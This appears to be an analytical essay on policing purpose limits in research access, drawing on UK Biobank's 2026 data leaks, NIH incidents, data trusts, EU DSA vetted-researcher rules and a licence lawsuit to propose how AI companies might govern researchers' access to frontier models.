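From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank let approved researchers download de-identified data (without names, addresses or other direct identifiers) to their own computers. Scientific journals often require authors to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded the data with the code, mostly to GitHub, a website for sharing software.

UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026, after an investigation by The Guardian, that de-identified health data had been accidentally published online. One of the exposed files contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking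 it to remove data.

Rory Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will. According to The Next Web, a Guardian reporter picked out one volunteer's hospital records from the volunteer's month and year of birth and some details of a major operation. The volunteer had cooperated, so this doesn't contradict Collins, but it shows that identification is possible.

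A rough calculation explains why so little information was enough. The volunteers were born over a span of about 30 years, or 360 months, so a file on 400,000 people has about 1,100 for each month of birth. Suppose one person in 10,000 had a particular operation in a particular month. The expected number of other people who match both facts is then

1,100 × 1/10,000 = 0.11

so a record that matches is probably the right one. The frequency of the operation is invented, and a common operation with an uncertain date would leave many more candidates.

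The uploads were leaks by researchers who were doing approved work and made a mistake when they published it. Anyone who copied the files could then use them for any purpose without having signed anything, as happened with Meta's LLaMA weights.

UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and by June 2026 about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted it. Most may only have neglected the paperwork. The contract lets UK Biobank audit deletion, and the oversight committee told it to start, but an auditor can inspect only the computers that an institution discloses.

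### Data for sale

In 2024 UK Biobank moved most research to an online platform. With a few exceptions, researchers had to analyse the data there instead of downloading it, but they could still export their results.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer data on individual participants, and at least one of these described records on all 500,000.

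On 23 April the technology minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that the data could include age, sex, month and year of birth, social and economic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that he called the incident an "unacceptable abuse" of participants' trust. The Next Web's headline was wrong about the genomes, because the listings offered tables of data and UK Biobank had never allowed anyone to download whole genome sequences.

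Early reports described three approved institutions that had downloaded the data and put it up for sale. The oversight committee found something more complicated:

| Where UK Biobank traced the data | How it got out |
|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | According to the lead researcher, a postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's login, exported data and listed it |
| Tongji Hospital | According to the lead researcher, a temporary employee who was not on the project did the same through a registered researcher's account |
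| A screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, while a dataset obtained from the seller matched one at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Nobody has explained it |

These accounts come mostly from the institutions, which have a reason to blame a temporary employee, and UK Biobank could not verify them. If they are true, the people behind two of the listings never had permission to use the data for any purpose. Those cases would then be failures of access control, as when outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. The registered researchers may have broken the rules by sharing their logins, but nobody has shown that they knew about the sale.

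The platform's weakness is more relevant to AI. It blocked downloads of files UK Biobank had supplied but allowed researchers to download files they had made themselves. The committee believes the people involved altered the participant data to pass it off as results. UK Biobank had a policy against this and trained researchers on the policy, but nobody checked the files. An AI company that allows researchers to export only scores would have the same problem if it never checked the files.

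UK Biobank also had a contractor searching the internet for its data, but none of its controls detected the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought the charity might never have found out without the email. The listings were on a public website, and the sellers used the charity's name. A grantor would be even less likely to notice a former researcher privately using a method or dataset.

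### The response and what it cost

UK Biobank banned the institutions behind the three listings and closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. In a letter to participants that day, Collins promised to strictly limit the size of files researchers could take out, monitor those files daily for suspicious behaviour, and introduce an automated check of their contents by around the end of the year.

A size limit makes it harder to remove a whole dataset, but a small file can hold a lot of health data. Ten one-byte codes for each of 500,000 people take up 5 megabytes, about as much as a few detailed charts. Daily monitoring can detect a theft only after the file has gone. The committee therefore decided that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could check the contents of each file before it left.

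UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff because so many people use the platform. It had therefore been planning an automated system since 2025, and NHS England had already made such checks a condition for adding family doctors' records. The plan was sound, but UK Biobank had opened the platform to tens of thousands of people before the automated system was ready.

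UK Biobank repeatedly postponed the reopening. It first told researchers to expect access in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased return from September, with no downloads at first, a manual check with limited capacity later in the year, and the automated check by early 2027. Only institutions that had completed their training, annual reports and deletions would regain access. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added that outside experts had to confirm the platform was secure and that the public bodies supplying health records had to agree.

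On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had cleared the platform. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November. The staged reopening seemed close or under way by about the start of December, since the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear about it on 16 December.

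Closing the UK Biobank platform mostly harmed researchers who had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 of them when it closed the platform, and the closure cut off analyses that were still running. They wrote back about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funding milestones. UK Biobank covered storage charges and extended every project by six months, but an extension does little for a doctoral student whose own funding runs out. A closure of more than six months also delays any treatment that would have come from the research, though nobody can measure that effect yet.

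The closure is a good reason to check outputs from the start. It also helps explain why a grantor might be slow to punish a breach. If the only way to stop misuse is to shut everyone out, managers will want to be very sure before they act. An AI company that runs each research project in a separate account could suspend one team and leave the others working.

### What the investigations found

The oversight committee concluded that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data. It made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank (2026) accepted them all. They include telling a standing committee of the board about incidents within 24 hours, setting up a dedicated security team, auditing deletion, and reviewing the whole access process, including the use of tougher sanctions.

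Its members were not very independent. Three were UK Biobank trustees and two sat on its information governance committee. One of the trustees chairs the committee that oversees access, and the charity's general counsel, who had helped manage the response, served as secretary. In *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, the campaign group medConfidential called the result "neither comprehensive nor forensic". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it struck the right balance, and praised UK Biobank for not treating every researcher as a risk.

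The report is more candid than medConfidential's description suggests. It includes the 700 missing confirmations, the unexplained screenshot and the failure to detect the listings, all of which reflect badly on UK Biobank. But it barely addresses whether the charity had approved people it should have refused. It leaves that question to the later review of the access process, for which outside help is optional.

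The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has been making enquiries since UK Biobank notified it on 17 April. Its criminal investigators are separately looking at whether someone else committed an offence by obtaining or disclosing the data. Neither enquiry appears to have led to a published outcome by early December. A member of the House of Lords asked how many breaches involving UK Biobank had been reported to the regulator. In her answer, *UK Biobank*, the health minister Baroness Merron (2026) described the response to the April incident but gave no number.

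By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were leaving the study because of the incident. Earlier coverage of researchers in China using UK Biobank had led 166 to leave. These numbers are reassuring for the existing study, but they don't show how many people would volunteer for the next one.

*Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), published in July, sets expectations for how approved users get access to genomic data. UK Biobank was already following the "Five Safes" framework, which covers safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. It had counted its review of published papers as a check on outputs, but that review did not cover files that researchers took out and never published.

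### Sixty-three incidents in the United States

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, runs or supports many repositories of data from volunteers. Access to the more sensitive data works much as it does at UK Biobank. Researchers apply, a data access committee compares their plans with the uses the volunteers agreed to, and the researchers' institution signs an agreement.

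In January 2026, The New York Times reported at least 63 recorded incidents since 2007, across 28 repositories. Its main case involved the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows the brain development of thousands of American children. People obtained the study's data after submitting misleading applications, and a group of fringe researchers used it to argue that some races are more intelligent than others.

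If the applicants already planned this when they applied, it was deception rather than purpose drift, because NIH never properly granted the access. A committee that reads only the application can't detect a convincing lie. It would do better to look at what the applicants have published before, ask whom they work with, and compare later papers with the approved project. The last check comes too late to prevent the harm, because even if NIH cuts off the researchers, the children's families can't get a published paper out of circulation.

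The figure of 63 is a count, and it can't show how common misuse is. To turn it into a rate, one would need to know how many grants of access NIH made and what share of incidents it discovered. With N grants, a share d that led to one incident each, and a chance q that NIH recorded each incident, the expected count is Ndq, which gives

d = 63 / (Nq)

Suppose there were 100,000 grants and NIH recorded half of all incidents. Then about one grant in 800 involved an incident. If there were only 10,000 grants and NIH recorded one incident in 20, the figure would be about one in eight. Both pairs of numbers are invented, but they fit the recorded count equally well and would justify very different policies.

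Comparisons between repositories have the same weakness. A repository that audits its users will record more incidents than one that never checks, even if its users are better behaved. A file sent to the wrong person would also add as much to the total as a deliberate deception. Still, the count shows that misuse happens even under a system of committees and signed agreements. NIH at least kept records that reporters could examine, while AI companies have published nothing like them.

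### When the data becomes a model

A model trained on restricted data is harder to classify than a copied table. Foresight, a British project, shows how easily training one can stretch a purpose limit.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. Foresight predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. The data included family doctors' records that NHS England had gathered during the pandemic for Covid planning and research. In 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told them about this use, and NHS England paused the project.

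The researchers had approval for work related to Covid, and they could reasonably argue that a model has to learn about illness in general before it can predict how a pandemic affects it. But the same argument would bring almost any medical model within the limit, and the finished model can make predictions about diseases that have nothing to do with Covid. The grant named the subject of the research but did not, in effect, limit what the resulting model could do. A grant of access to a frontier model "for safety research" also names a subject without limiting what the result can do.

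The training took place in a secure environment run by the NHS, so NHS England could stop the work while it considered the objections. It would have had far less control if the researchers had already taken the weights away.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the project claimed success although its own preprint contains no evidence of it. Whether the model works matters less to the purpose limit than to the case for relaxing it, since a weak result is a poor reason to make an exception. medConfidential also complains that UK Biobank and other approved studies may now reuse data that the public was told was for the pandemic only. There is a stronger argument for UK Biobank than for Foresight here, because its volunteers agreed to let it follow their health records. Even so, a promise about why the records were gathered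 changed after the gathering was over.

NIH is stricter about models. In a March 2025 notice, it told users of its controlled human genomic data that a generative model trained on the data counts as a derivative of it. They may not share such a model, or its weights, with anyone outside the approved project. NIH was worried that a model could memorise some of its training data and that someone could then extract it. UK Biobank's oversight committee also sees a "reasonable prospect" of this happening and wants a faster review of the risk.

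The NIH rule is easy to apply because a reviewer needs to know only what data went into the model, and doesn't have to prove that the model would leak it. But the rule also stops other scientists from testing a published model or building on it, even if the model reveals nothing about anyone.

Memorisation is only part of the problem, because the model in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example of the hospital and the insurer could do harm even if nobody could recover a record from it. Selling such a model would not breach confidentiality, and NIH's rule would prevent the sale only because it restricts all sharing. If NIH later allowed researchers to share models that pass a leakage test, it would need a separate limit on what people may use them for.

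### What carries over to AI models

Much of the procedure would transfer easily. An AI company could approve specific projects instead of a field, name the people allowed to work on each, require a yearly report, and compare publications and patents with the application. UK Biobank's experience suggests that it should also check files before they leave and confirm deletion as each project ends, before hundreds of overdue confirmations pile up. The two kinds of material differ in several ways, though, which affect how well these measures would work:

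| | UK Biobank's data | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Volunteers agreed to a purpose and can withdraw | The company sets the purpose |
| What is easy to copy | Tables of health data | Saved outputs, methods and datasets |
| What is hard to copy | Whole genome sequences | Weights |
| Commercial value | The charity loses little when others profit | The developer can lose sales |
| Competition | The charity does not compete with applicants | Applicants may work for a rival, or join one later |
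| Useful life | Decades | Often a year or two |

The volunteers' consent gives UK Biobank's purpose limit a basis that the charity can't easily rewrite to suit itself. It also means that people outside the charity will complain if the limit is broken. UK Biobank had to write to hundreds of thousands of people about the listings, and ministers had to answer questions in Parliament. When an AI company finds that a researcher has drifted from the approved purpose, it often has no comparable group to tell and can end the access quietly. The exception is research that uses people's conversations or personal data, because those people are a comparable group. For most other grants, the company would have to create outside pressure itself, for instance by publishing its approved projects, as UK Biobank does.

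Large files are easier to keep on a platform than small ones. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a transfer of that size should be easy to notice. But the 52,000 examples used to train Stanford's Alpaca take up a few tens of megabytes at most. Saved outputs are therefore much more like the tables that turned up on Xianyu than the genomes that stayed on the platform, and a company that guards only the weights would repeat UK Biobank's mistake of protecting only the large files.

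A volunteer's medical history stays sensitive for life and useful to scientists for decades, so a forgotten copy from 2014 is still a problem for a biobank. But a transcript from a frontier model loses most of its commercial value once better models are on sale, so an AI company could let many of its restrictions on outputs expire after two or three years. Researchers would find temporary restrictions easier to accept. The company should make an exception for anything that stays dangerous, such as a working method for making a pathogen.

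UK Biobank is a charity and has little reason to care who profits from its data. If two drug companies use the same data, it loses nothing, and both must return their results for others to use. An AI developer sells access to its model, so a grantee who distils the model or copies a training method may take some of its customers. The developer therefore has reason to limit commercial use, and few start-ups would agree to share their results with everyone.

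The same interest makes the developer a worse judge of applications than UK Biobank. UK Biobank's access committee may be too lenient or too strict, but it gains nothing by turning down a good study. An AI company might gain a lot by refusing a researcher likely to embarrass it or join a competitor, and it could call the refusal a safety decision. Copying UK Biobank's forms and committees would not remove this conflict of interest, because the committees would still work for the company.

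## Data trusts and other independent gatekeepers

An AI company could let an outside body decide who gets research access and check whether they use it for the approved purpose. People have little experience of this with AI models, but they have tried it with data, through data trusts and more recently through regulators.

### Trusts in law

In a legal trust, a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who manages them for a beneficiary. A grandparent might put shares in trust to pay for a child's education and appoint a solicitor as trustee. The solicitor controls the shares but may spend the dividends only on the child's education. A trust can also serve a purpose instead of a person, if the law lets someone enforce it.

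Trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) describes it as a duty of undivided loyalty. Trustees may accept payment for their work, but they can't profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If someone sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust.

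Delacroix and Lawrence wanted to use this arrangement for personal data. Individuals rarely have the time or knowledge to use their rights under the GDPR, so they would pool those rights in a trust and be both its settlors and its beneficiaries. A trustee for 10,000 people with diabetes, for example, could let a university study their records, refuse access to an insurer, and demand that the university erase the data if it broke the terms. There would be many trusts with different policies, and people could switch between them.

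The company that collects the data could not be the trustee. Law scholar Jack Balkin suggested that online companies accept limited fiduciary duties to their users, but Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company can't be wholly loyal to its users while trying to make as much money as possible from their data for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on prescriptions.

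The proposal has legal difficulties. According to *Structure of a data trust*, by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the law doesn't recognise data as property, so nobody can hold it in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that the trust would hold people's rights over the data. But *Terms of Care* (2026), a paper on data governance by disability communities, reports that people can't currently give a trustee their GDPR rights to move or erase data. Delacroix and Lawrence think a trustee needs those two rights most. Without them, the diabetics' trustee could negotiate with the university but couldn't carry out its main threat.

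A trust for model access might avoid this problem, because the AI company could create the rights by contract. For instance, it could promise a trustee 5,000 hours of fine-tuning a year on its best model, and the trustee would share them out among safety researchers. The trustee would hold a right to access without owning the model. However, the company would be the settlor and the most powerful party, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence designed their trusts to strengthen the weakest.

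### Pilots in Britain

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, ran three government-funded pilots that ended in March 2019. They looked at sharing data to fight the illegal wildlife trade, reduce food waste, and improve public services in the London borough of Greenwich.

The wildlife pilot is the most relevant to purpose limits. One idea was to pool images to train software that helps border officers recognise illegal animal products. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), academics who collected data for research had different interests from developers who wanted to build applications with it, and a trustee might be able to settle such conflicts. Neither side would control the trustee's decisions. But the pilot only explored whether a data trust could help. When it ended, the ODI's partner was still looking for money to set one up.

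None of the three created a legal trust. The Open Data Institute says its data trusts "are not legal trusts", although they borrow the idea of trustees with binding responsibilities. It considered British trust law "inappropriate" for the purpose and recommended finding a suitable corporate structure, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

A later survey of 45 people working on data trusts and similar projects found that existing projects performed many of a data trust's functions, but that performing all of them "remains a challenge" (Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, 2021). A second round of British pilots began in 2022. It included a trust for the fishing town of Brixham, one linked to a study of Scottish children from birth, and one for family doctors' records (University of Cambridge, *How can we… use AI to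 support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, 2023). In 2025 Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, were still considering the case for a charitable trust for such records. There is some evidence that people like the idea of data trusts, but very little on whether a trust can catch someone who breaks a purpose limit.

### Toronto's Urban Data Trust

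In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won the right to plan a "smart" district on 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront. Sensors throughout the district would collect data, and many residents worried about what companies would do with it. Dezeen's *Sidewalk Labs advances plans for Toronto smart city* connects the controversy to the then-recent scandal over Facebook and Cambridge Analytica. According to MIT Technology Review, Sidewalk's privacy adviser, Ann Cavoukian, resigned over what other companies could do with the data.

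In its June 2019 plan, Sidewalk proposed an independent non-profit called the Urban Data Trust. Anyone who wanted to collect or use "urban data" would apply to it and explain the intended use. It could attach conditions, audit users and remove sensors. *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* (Scassa, 2020) explains that Sidewalk expressly did not mean "trust" in the legal sense. The body would depend partly on fees from the people it regulated, and would probably have had no enforcement powers beyond its contracts.

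The trust's scope was also unclear. Sidewalk defined urban data by where it was collected, so a parking garage would need the trust's approval for its security cameras, and the elected city council would need it for its own sensors. But data from a customer's dealings with a company, such as a ride-sharing firm's trip and payment records, would be exempt. One critic, Sean McDonald, pointed out that the most sensitive data would therefore stay in private hands.

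On 31 October 2019 Sidewalk agreed to drop the trust, and Waterfront Toronto, the public development corporation that had commissioned the plan, took over data governance for the project. Sidewalk abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty, so the trust was never tested in operation. Scassa thinks the design was flawed from the start because Sidewalk had produced it without the people and institutions that had an interest in the data. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by setting up an independent body but keeping the power to define "research access", which would let it move its most valuable models outside the body's control.

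### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which worried people in Toronto, began with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University who ran a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on users' friends as well, and it later estimated that the app could have collected data on up to 87 million people. In 2014 Kogan's private company passed data to the business behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

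Facebook said Kogan had presented the app as academic research and had broken its rules by passing on the data. Kogan said he had moved an earlier research app to his company and changed its terms to allow commercial use, and that Facebook hadn't objected. If so, anyone at Facebook who read the terms could have seen that the app's purpose had changed. The change resembles purpose drift, though the data collected for the consultancy was probably intended for commercial use from the start.

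Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. It removed the app, asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that it had been. Facebook did not suspend Cambridge Analytica until March 2018, when journalists reported that copies had survived. Facebook alone had set the rule, allowed the app onto its platform and investigated the breach, and telling the public earlier would have embarrassed it.

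The case gave platforms a reason to restrict outsiders' access to data, but it also made governments want independent researchers to be able to study the platforms. The European Union tried to meet both demands by having public officials vet researchers.

### Vetted researchers under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a way to get internal data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A more detailed set of rules, the delegated act of July 2025, took effect on 29 October that year, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The procedure works like this:

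1. *Application.* The researcher describes the project and the data it needs on an online portal. The application goes to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The coordinator in the researcher's own country may do a first assessment, but the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For platforms based in Ireland, that is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.
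2. *Vetting.* The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and be able to keep the data secure. The request must be proportionate. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* adds that the project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them, and that the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
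3. *Request.* If the researcher passes, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" on their behalf, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains.
4. *Objection.* The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or providing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide, and the delegated act adds a procedure for mediation, according to Hogan Lovells.
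5. *Withdrawal.* If the coordinator finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, it ends the access. It can investigate on its own initiative or after a tip, and must let the researcher respond first.

The platform can report a suspected change of purpose, but the coordinator judges whether one has happened. This is an improvement on Facebook's position in 2015. The conditions would also have required Kogan to disclose his company and its client, although a dishonest applicant could omit them.

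The test of commercial independence is hard to apply. The Polish regulator UKE, in *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data*, summarizes the test as having "no commercial ties". A strict reading might exclude a professor who advises a technology company on something unrelated. Applied to AI, the conditions would probably also exclude Apollo Research, which is now a for-profit company, even though AI companies consider it one of the more useful testers. An AI scheme would need either a looser test or a separate route for commercial evaluators.

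### Disputes so far

Most public disputes have been about whether researchers can get any data at all. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its transparency and researcher access and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

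Platforms and researchers also disagree about what counts as data. The Act does not define the word, and platforms tend to read it as aggregated, anonymous datasets that they have defined in advance, according to a summary of Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*. Such datasets suit some statistical work but are of little use to researchers who need to read individual posts in context.

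Article 40 now also covers at least one AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the category was an odd choice, but the Act has none for AI services. A newly listed service has four months to comply, so vetted researchers should be able to start requesting data from OpenAI around the end of 2026. They might ask how ChatGPT answers questions about an election. They are much less likely to get weights or activations, because OpenAI could object that these are trade secrets.

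There seem to be few public figures on how many applications have succeeded, and no coordinator appears to have announced withdrawing someone's access for a change of purpose. After a year, the scheme provides better evidence of how to limit a company's power to refuse access than of how to police researchers once they have it.

### Mozilla's proposal for AI models

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, recommended a similar arrangement for closed AI models two years before ChatGPT was added to the list. The report covered six developers and concluded that their control over access let them favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Selection was also opaque. OpenAI didn't reply to unsuccessful applicants for its research credits, and researchers had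 a "strong impression" that knowing someone at the company helped.

They recommend that developers stop being the final judges of who deserves privileged access. An independent body would vet researchers, hand out free credit and authorise deeper access to models, internal data and documents. It could start as a voluntary scheme, run by an existing public body or funded by the industry. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss two ways to organise it:

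- A review board could assess proposals and advise the developer, which would keep the final decision. This is an earlier idea from researchers at Stanford.
- Each of several organisations could get its own API key, share access among researchers it knows, and take responsibility for misuse. This spreads the work and makes it harder for one body to shut out a whole line of research.

Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that a voluntary scheme would be enough, because in 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute was struggling to get models before release. They suggested legislation modelled on Article 40, with similarly narrow grounds for refusal. Governments have since obtained much more early access through agreements, which weakens the practical case for legally requiring companies to give government testers access. Independent academics still depend largely on the companies' goodwill.

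The recommendation is mostly about admission. It leaves the length of access, confidentiality and publication to a later consultation, and it has no procedure for a researcher whose purpose changes. The report also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance. If the developer's software flagged an account, a reviewer could then compare its activity with the plan. Harrington and Vermeulen mean this to protect honest researchers from suspension, but the comparison could also reveal purpose drift.

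### The case for an independent trustee

Together these proposals suggest an argument for giving control over research access to an independent trustee:

1. AI companies have a conflict of interest when they decide who gets access and whether they have kept to its purpose.
2. An outside body can judge purpose at least as well.
3. It can do so without making the model or the company's secrets less safe.
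4. It will stay faithful to its own purpose.

There is also an unstated assumption that the company will supply the model.

### Which decisions the conflict affects

The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't always make a company lenient:

| Decision | The company's likely bias |
|---|---|
| Whether to admit a critic | Towards refusal |
| Whether to admit a friendly researcher | Towards approval |
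| Whether a researcher has helped a competitor | Towards finding a breach |
| Whether to announce a breach | Towards silence |
| Whether the company has misused testers' findings | Towards finding no breach |

A company has a strong incentive to look for researchers who are distilling its model for a rival, and a trustee on a fixed salary might look less hard. The case for using outsiders is therefore stronger for admission, disputes and complaints against the company than for routine monitoring. The company could keep watching its servers and report suspicious activity, as a platform can under the DSA.

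### Whether outsiders can judge purpose

An outside body would face the same ambiguous logs as a company, so it would do best with conditions it can check from documents, such as funding, affiliations and a registered list of experiments.

A trustee that served several companies might detect misuse involving more than one of them. If a team with access to models from two developers used a confidential training method from the first to improve the second's model, neither developer could see the whole pattern, but a trustee with both sets of records might. The trustee would need staff who understand training methods, though, and most such people work for AI companies, used to work for them, or want access themselves. Harrington and Vermeulen expect the shortage of experts to make existing specialist bodies more likely to take on the job.

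Good review is also expensive. If ten staff cost $200,000 each a year and handle 200 applications, each application costs

10 × $200,000 / 200 = $10,000

or ten times the $1,000 of free credit that some companies offer. These staffing figures are invented, but they suggest that full review makes sense only for deep access, such as fine-tuning an unreleased model. A simple check of identity and affiliation would do for credits on public models.

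### Keeping the material safe

A trustee doesn't have to store a copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second target. *PrivTru* (2025), a design for a data trustee, distinguishes between trustees that store data and those that only pass it from the source to the user. Its software calculates the least information the trustee must request to answer a query, to limit what the trustee learns.

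The same idea would partly work for AI models. The weights could stay on the developer's servers while the trustee approved projects and issued credentials. But a trustee investigating possible drift would need information that privacy designs are meant to withhold, including prompts, training files and perhaps the company's secret methods. It could inspect these on the company's premises and keep only its findings. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but the trustee would then depend on the company to show it complete records.

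### Who keeps the trustee on purpose

UK Biobank has trustees, a charitable mission and an access committee, but people still disputed whether it had kept its promise about insurers. Its independence from those who receive its data didn't prevent that dispute, and the same independence wouldn't stop a trustee that controls access to AI models from gradually widening what it accepts as "safety research".

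Funding could bias a gatekeeper in either direction. A body paid by AI companies may avoid decisions that upset them, and one paid by applicants, as Toronto's partly would have been, earns more if it attracts more projects. If the government pays, officials may want access to serve security or industrial policy, as the secret lists of trusted partners in the United States illustrate. A levy on AI companies, fixed by law for several years, would probably be the least bad source, because no company could withdraw its share after an unwelcome decision.

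Unlike an ordinary contract, a fiduciary duty would require a trustee's director to justify to a court the approval of a project in which the director owned shares. But somebody has to know about the shares and have the right to sue. If the beneficiary is "the public", it may be unclear who has that right, so the founding document should give it to someone specific, such as a regulator or a panel of researchers. Publishing each approved project and its funders would help them check for conflicts of interest.

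A waiting period before senior staff could join an AI company would reduce another form of capture. It would also shrink an already small pool of candidates, and public salaries are well below what those companies pay.

### The power to withhold the model

The arrangements described so far work only if the trustee has access to give, and a company can quickly take that access away, as social media companies have done. X ended free API access for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers widely used to study its platforms. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap since then between the need for independent evidence and researchers' ability to get it.

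An AI company that disliked a trustee's decisions could undermine the scheme without ending it, by offering an old model, slowing down the API or delaying an answer until the product had launched. A voluntary agreement could prevent some of this if it promised a set amount of access for three years, including access to each new model within a certain time, and let the company refuse a project only for listed security reasons. The trustee could sue if the company broke the agreement, but the company wouldn't have to renew it.

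Legislation could require a company to give researchers access, but it would also give officials more influence over research. The DSA reduces that danger by requiring the coordinator to apply published conditions and letting the platform object. However, X was still working on its compliance nearly three years after its obligations began, and a frontier model may be obsolete well before a dispute that long is over. A law for AI access would need deadlines measured in weeks, and perhaps a rule that researchers get provisional access in a secure environment while the company argues its case.

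## Legal penalties for breaking a purpose limit

An AI company that suspects a research team of purpose drift can usually cut off its access without going to court. If the company wants compensation, or wants a derivative destroyed, it needs the law. These are the main tools in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based:

| Tool | Who acts | What they must prove | Main remedy | Does it reach someone who received a derivative? |
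|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The grantor | The grantee broke a term | Compensation for the grantor's loss, sometimes a court order | Rarely |
| Copyright licence | The copyright owner | Someone copied protected material outside the licence | A ban on use, damages, the infringer's profits | Yes, if the derivative contains protected material |
| Trade secret law | The owner of the secret | The owner kept the information secret, and someone took or used it improperly | A ban on use, damages | Yes, if the recipient knew or should have known |
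| Funding sanctions | The research funder | The grantee broke the terms of its award | Loss of money, exclusion from later awards | No |
| Regulator's order | A public authority | The company broke a law that the authority enforces | Deletion of data and models, limits on future conduct | Rarely |

### A research-only licence in court

The closest live test of a research-only contract involves court decisions rather than frontier models. In December 2021 Fastcase, an American legal publisher, licensed its database of US cases to Alexi, a Toronto company that sold legal research memos. The contract allowed "internal research purposes" and barred use "for commercial purposes" or in competition with Fastcase. Alexi later launched a chat service that answers customers' legal questions and links to the full text of cases. Fastcase ended the licence and sued in late 2025, as Proskauer's *Data License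 Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) explains.

LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments. Fastcase argues that Alexi's customers now do the research themselves, so the research is no longer internal. Alexi replies that its software, not its customers, searches the database, and that the contract never required a human to do the searching. It adds that Fastcase always knew Alexi sold its memos, and that the licence would have been useless from the first day if "commercial purposes" covered every paid product.

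Fastcase seems to have the better argument on "internal", since customers who ask follow-up questions and open the cases are doing something very close to research. Alexi's point about commercial use is also strong, and a start-up with model access "for non-commercial research" could make a similar argument. The judge scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026 and appears not to have ruled by early December.

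Proskauer, a law firm, advises parties to name specifics such as fine-tuning, weights and outputs instead of relying on general words, and to say whether the licence covers future technology. Fastcase could end its contract with Alexi only after giving 30 days' written notice and a chance to fix the breach, and Alexi says the notice was too vague to count. Thirty days is ample time to copy saved outputs, so a grant of research access needs a separate right to suspend access immediately.

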